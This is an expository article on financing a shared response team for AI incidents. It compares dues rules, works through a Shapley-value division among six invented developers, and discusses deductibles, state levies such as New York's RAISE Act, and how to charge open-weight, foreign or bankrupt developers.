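| Rule | Who gains most | What it encourages | How to game it | Cash when an incident starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dues | The largest developers | Small developers to stay out | Two companies share one membership | Yes |
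| Dues by revenue or training compute | Developers that score low on the chosen measure | Little extra care | Moving revenue to an affiliate, training just below a threshold | Yes |
| Risk-rated premiums | Careful developers | Precautions an inspector can see | Ticking boxes, hiding near-misses | Yes |
| Retainer plus call-out fees | Developers that rarely call | Keeping capable staff in-house | Calling late or not at all | Enough for standing costs |
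| Retrospective assessments | Every member, until an incident | Members to watch each other | Leaving before the bill arrives | No |
| Statutory levy | Developers that would have paid anyway | Lobbying over who must pay | Staying just outside the legal definition | Yes, after the first collection |
| General taxation | Developers | No extra care | Cutting in-house staff and relying on public help | Yes, unless legislators have cut the budget |

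Retrospective assessments can't be the main funding for a standing team, because responders need salaries in months when nothing happens. They suit losses that are too large and rare to save for, such as compensation after a catastrophe. Even then, some members may be unable to pay. If six members owe victims $300 million in equal parts, each pays $50 million, but if the two smallest are bankrupt, the other four have to pay $75 million each. Members could also leave when they expect a bill. Shipowners' mutual insurers discourage this by charging departing members a final sum towards bills that haven't arrived yet.

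### One team for six developers

In this invented example, two small developers each need a response team costing $10 million a year, two medium ones each need a $20 million team, and two large ones each need a $60 million team. Separate teams would cost $180 million a year in total. If the developers rarely need help at the same time, one $60 million team can serve all six.

Equal dues would be $10 million each. The small developers would save nothing, since each could have its own team for the same price. The four small and medium developers would together pay $40 million, although a $20 million team would be enough for them. They would save money by leaving to run their own pool, and the two large developers would then pay $30 million each.

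The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a better method in 1953. If the developers joined one at a time, each would pay for whatever capacity it added. A developer's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders, as *Cost-sharing in Parking Games* (2023) explains. A small developer adds $10 million to the cost if it joins first, which happens in one-sixth of the orders. Otherwise the team is already large enough and it adds nothing. Its share is therefore one-sixth of $10 million, or about $1.67 million.

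There is a quicker way to find all the shares, which is to charge each layer of cost equally to the developers that need it:

- All six need the first $10 million, so each pays $1.67 million.
- The four medium and large developers need the next $10 million, so each pays another $2.5 million.
- Only the two large developers need the last $40 million, so each pays another $20 million.

*Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) calls a problem like this, in which the largest need in a group sets the group's cost, an "airport game". The name comes from sharing the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different runway lengths.

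The last column of the table is based on assumed annual revenues of $0.5 billion for each small developer, $5 billion for each medium one and $30 billion for each large one. All other figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Developer | Own team | Equal dues | Shapley division | Dues by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each small | 10 | 10 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Each medium | 20 | 10 | 4.17 | 4.23 |
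| Each large | 60 | 10 | 24.17 | 25.35 |
| All six | 180 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Under the Shapley division, no group of developers would pay less by leaving and funding its own team. The two small developers together pay $3.33 million, but their own team would cost $10 million. The four small and medium developers together pay $11.67 million, but their own team would cost $20 million. Any group that includes a large developer would need a $60 million team, which is as much as all six developers pay together. Economists say such a division is in the "core".

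The Shapley value isn't always in the core. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) describes it as the only method that meets four conditions, which don't include being in the core. The shares must cover the whole cost, members that add the same cost must pay the same, a member that never adds any cost must pay nothing, and dividing two budgets separately must give the same result as dividing their total. According to *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009), the Shapley value is always in the core if the game is "convex". For shared costs, this means that a newcomer never adds more to a large group's bill than to a small group's. That holds in this example, but it might not if each new member's unfamiliar systems made the team harder to run.

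Developers may also need different kinds of capacity. *Cost allocation problems on highways with grouped users* (2023) models a road whose users each travel on some sections, and a group's cost is the total cost of every section that at least one member uses. A response team could divide its budget the same way. If $12 million of the top layer paid for reserved servers, and one large developer already had enough of its own, the other large developer would pay the full $12 million. The first developer's total share would then be $18.17 million, and the second's would be $30.17 million.

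The weakness of this method is that developers may understate their needs. If one large developer claimed to need only a $20 million team, its share would fall from $24.17 million to $4.17 million, and the other large developer would pay the missing $20 million. If a member needed more help than it had declared, it would be better for the team to send the help and then charge the member for the years it underpaid. Refusing would punish anyone the member's agents were harming. An independent assessor could also estimate needs from the number of agents each developer runs and the access they have.

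### What to measure

Revenue is much easier to check than need, and dividing the cost by revenue gives almost the same result in the table as the Shapley division, but only because the invented revenues rise roughly in line with needs. Suppose one medium developer belongs to a group that also sells advertising and has $300 billion in annual revenue. If dues were based on the group's total revenue, that developer would owe $49 million, and it would leave because its own team would cost $20 million.

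Counting only revenue from AI would help, but accountants would have to decide how much of a search engine's income comes from AI. A Senate bill on public ownership of AI companies would go further and require the largest companies to separate their AI businesses from the rest, according to the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*.

A measure based on revenue also misses a developer that spends billions on training before it has much to sell. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A developer has to meet both thresholds, so one with no revenue would not be covered however much it spent. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million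 Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that a proposed update to New York's RAISE Act would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years.

Spending would be a poor basis for dues if it included safety work. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation as development spending. The bill uses this figure only to decide which developers it covers, but dues proportional to it would rise when a developer hired more security staff.

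Training compute avoids that problem, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to danger. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that more efficient methods may let developers match today's best models with less compute. It recommends that regulators review their compute threshold on a fixed schedule.

Risk-rated premiums are the only dues in the table that directly reward care. The network gateway checks in the earlier example cost $2 million a year, but a shared team reduced their value to the developer to $1.5 million. A premium discount of more than $500,000 a year would make the checks worth keeping.

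Such premiums are hard to set accurately with so few past incidents. Trout notes that critics of relying on insurers cite cases in which insurers underpriced coverage to win customers, or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information. If an AI pool raised premiums after every reported near-miss, its members would soon report fewer of them. The pool should base discounts on controls that it has tested itself.

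### Fees for calling and deductibles

If calls are free, a developer could drop its own night shift and ask the shared team to look at every routine alert. A call-out fee discourages this. Members pay a retainer for the team's standing costs, plus the fee each time they use it, much as companies often pay forensic firms.

The same fee can delay calls the team needs to receive. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at two in the morning, and waiting until nine will cost the developer $3 million if the alarm is real. If a call costs $400,000, the developer saves money by waiting unless it thinks the alarm has more than a 13% chance of being real. Most alarms probably seem less likely to be real than that. OpenAI's on-call staff thought the alert of 27 June was minor, and a fee would have given them another reason not to ask for help. The developer's calculation also excludes harm to anyone else.

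A fixed deductible works better because the developer pays it only for a confirmed incident. But a developer may still wait, hoping to fix the problem quietly and avoid the charge. If it thinks it has a 40% chance of doing so, waiting saves it 40% of the deductible on average and costs it $3 million. It should therefore call immediately if the deductible is below $7.5 million, however weak the alarm.

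That is too low to keep the developer careful. In the gateway example, the developer would keep its checks only if each incident cost it more than $10 million. If the developer pays the deductible only when it calls for help, no single amount can be both low enough that it calls and high enough to keep it careful.

The pool could solve this by charging the deductible for every serious incident, whether or not the developer asked for help. With a $15 million deductible, waiting would save money only if the developer had more than a 20% chance of keeping the incident secret. The chance should be lower than that if victims can call the team themselves and auditors check the developer's logs. Members would reasonably object to paying $15 million for an incident they handled well alone, so the pool could count what they spent on helping victims towards the deductible.

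### Proposals to charge AI developers

New York has already passed a levy. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million will pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of the state office that oversees them, and may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without paying. The Act doesn't specify whether the shares should be based on revenue, compute or something else, so the state could choose any of the measures above. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

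A proposed California ballot initiative would create a state AI Safety Commission with the power to investigate developers and issue emergency orders. Companies would pay a registration fee and then up to 0.5% of their California revenue each year, or in some cases a charge based on their research spending in the state. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) estimates that the measure would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year. At the full 0.5% rate, funding the $60 million team in the example would take $12 billion of California revenue.

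The initiative also deals sensibly with the shortage of cash in a levy's first year. If the registration fees are too small to set up the commission, the state can advance up to $10 million, which the commission must repay with interest within three years of the first annual charges. The initiative, Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, argues that workers and the public bear the costs of AI's harms while developers receive most of the benefits.

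Other proposals involve far more money but have different purposes. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% federal tax, and DuckDuckGo's founder said the company would pay 10% on its use of AI tokens, the word fragments that models process (Fortune (2026) reports both in an article about job losses). Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would impose a one-time tax of 50% of the biggest AI companies' stock to create a public wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, cloud computing, AI revenue and windfall profits, among others. The reasons given in its summary include making data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities, but not funding incident response.

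A body that depends on developers' money also needs protection from them. Under the Shapley division, the two large developers would provide about 81% of the team's budget, and either could threaten to withhold its share after a critical report. ARI's blueprint addresses a similar problem for private organisations that might examine developers. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the examiners, and no examiner could get more than a set share of its income from one developer. A strict cap would be hard to apply to a shared response team, since each large developer would provide about 40% of the budget, but a regulator's fund would suit it.

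Some federal proposals give developers more direct control. The FRONTIER Act would have each large developer hire the auditor that checks whether it follows its own safety framework. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that Anthropic's draft bill could let AI companies pay the salaries of the evaluators who decide whether a model is dangerous enough to halt. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July it was still unclear who would pay for the Trump administration's version of the industry-funded standards body Hassabis proposed.

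### Companies that are hard to charge

**Open-weight developers** may earn little from models that thousands of people run, in which case they would owe almost nothing if dues were based on revenue. A tax on tokens would be hard to collect from people running copies on private machines. Training compute is a better basis because a regulator can measure it before release. Since the developer can't recall the model, it could pay a single fee in advance towards future incidents. A high fee would discourage open releases, including ones that help defenders, so regulators could reduce it for models that outside testers consider low-risk.

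Foreign developers may have no office or bank account in the country that wants to charge them. The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, but the state could struggle to collect from a company that refused to pay. It would be easier to charge the cloud companies that host the model and let them pass on the cost. That charge still wouldn't cover people who download a foreign open-weight model and run it at home.

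For a start-up with 40 employees, even the $1.67 million Shapley share is about $42,000 per employee. If the pool admitted both small developers for free, each of the other four would pay only $830,000 more. The larger developers should probably accept this for their own safety.

Exemptions can encourage companies to keep their reported size below the cutoff. ARI's blueprint would cover only developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If reaching the spending threshold triggered a $1.67 million charge, a company might stop at $99 million. A charge of 0.5% on spending above $100 million would avoid the jump, since a company that spent $101 million would owe $5,000.

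Cloud providers could pay partly by reserving servers for the team. The pool should value those servers at what they cost the provider, because list prices would let the provider claim to have contributed more than it spent. Companies that both rent out computing power and develop models, such as Google and Microsoft, would need a credit to avoid paying twice.

If joining a response pool is voluntary, developers may respond better to a reward. Ball (2025) proposes that developers that opt in to certification by private bodies be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The same offer could attract members to the pool, but victims would lose a way to get compensation. ARI opposes giving developers any immunity for compliance. A safer reward would be to let membership satisfy part of a legal duty to plan for incidents.

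Victims that can't pay for help, such as a hospital or a small distributor, should get it free, while a large company with cyber insurance could pay through its insurer. The team could then recover its costs from the developer responsible. If developers owned the team, it would be suing one of its owners, so only the independent directors should decide whether to bring a claim.

### When the developer is unknown or bankrupt

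Tracing an agent can take days, as it did in the Hugging Face case, and a victim can't wait that long for help. The team should pay first and look for someone to bill later, as the US oil spill fund does. If the team never finds the source, the simplest option is to charge all members in their usual shares.

However, this rule would reward a guilty developer for hiding its role. Suppose a response costs $30 million. A small developer that admitted responsibility might have to pay all of it, but would pay only its usual share, about $830,000, if nobody traced the agent. The charter should therefore require members to keep complete agent logs and let auditors search them after an unexplained incident. A member with missing logs could pay a much larger share.

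The culprit may also be a criminal using a stolen or open-weight model. If responding to such an attack is very expensive, members would have good reason to object to paying. Taxpayers could cover the cost above an agreed limit, since the public would benefit from the response.

A known developer may be unable to pay. Trout uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for companies whose assets are too small to cover the harm they might cause. These companies have less reason to prevent a disaster because they can't lose more than they own. The pool couldn't rely on collecting a $15 million deductible from a bankrupt company, so it would need a deposit or proof of insurance before a risky training run begins.

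Even a huge developer could run out of money. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. If a developer with such commitments lost most of its customers after an incident, its suppliers would compete with the incident's victims for its remaining money.

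*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three layers of protection. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federally backed reinsurance would cover extreme losses. Victims could then seek compensation even if the developer failed, but the shared team would still need its own cash for the first days of an incident.

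*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) suggests that catastrophe bonds could provide money beyond what insurers will offer. Investors put up cash in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of the cash if a defined disaster happens. The money is still available if the developer goes bankrupt. The difficulty, as with the spare transformer programme, is deciding which disasters count.
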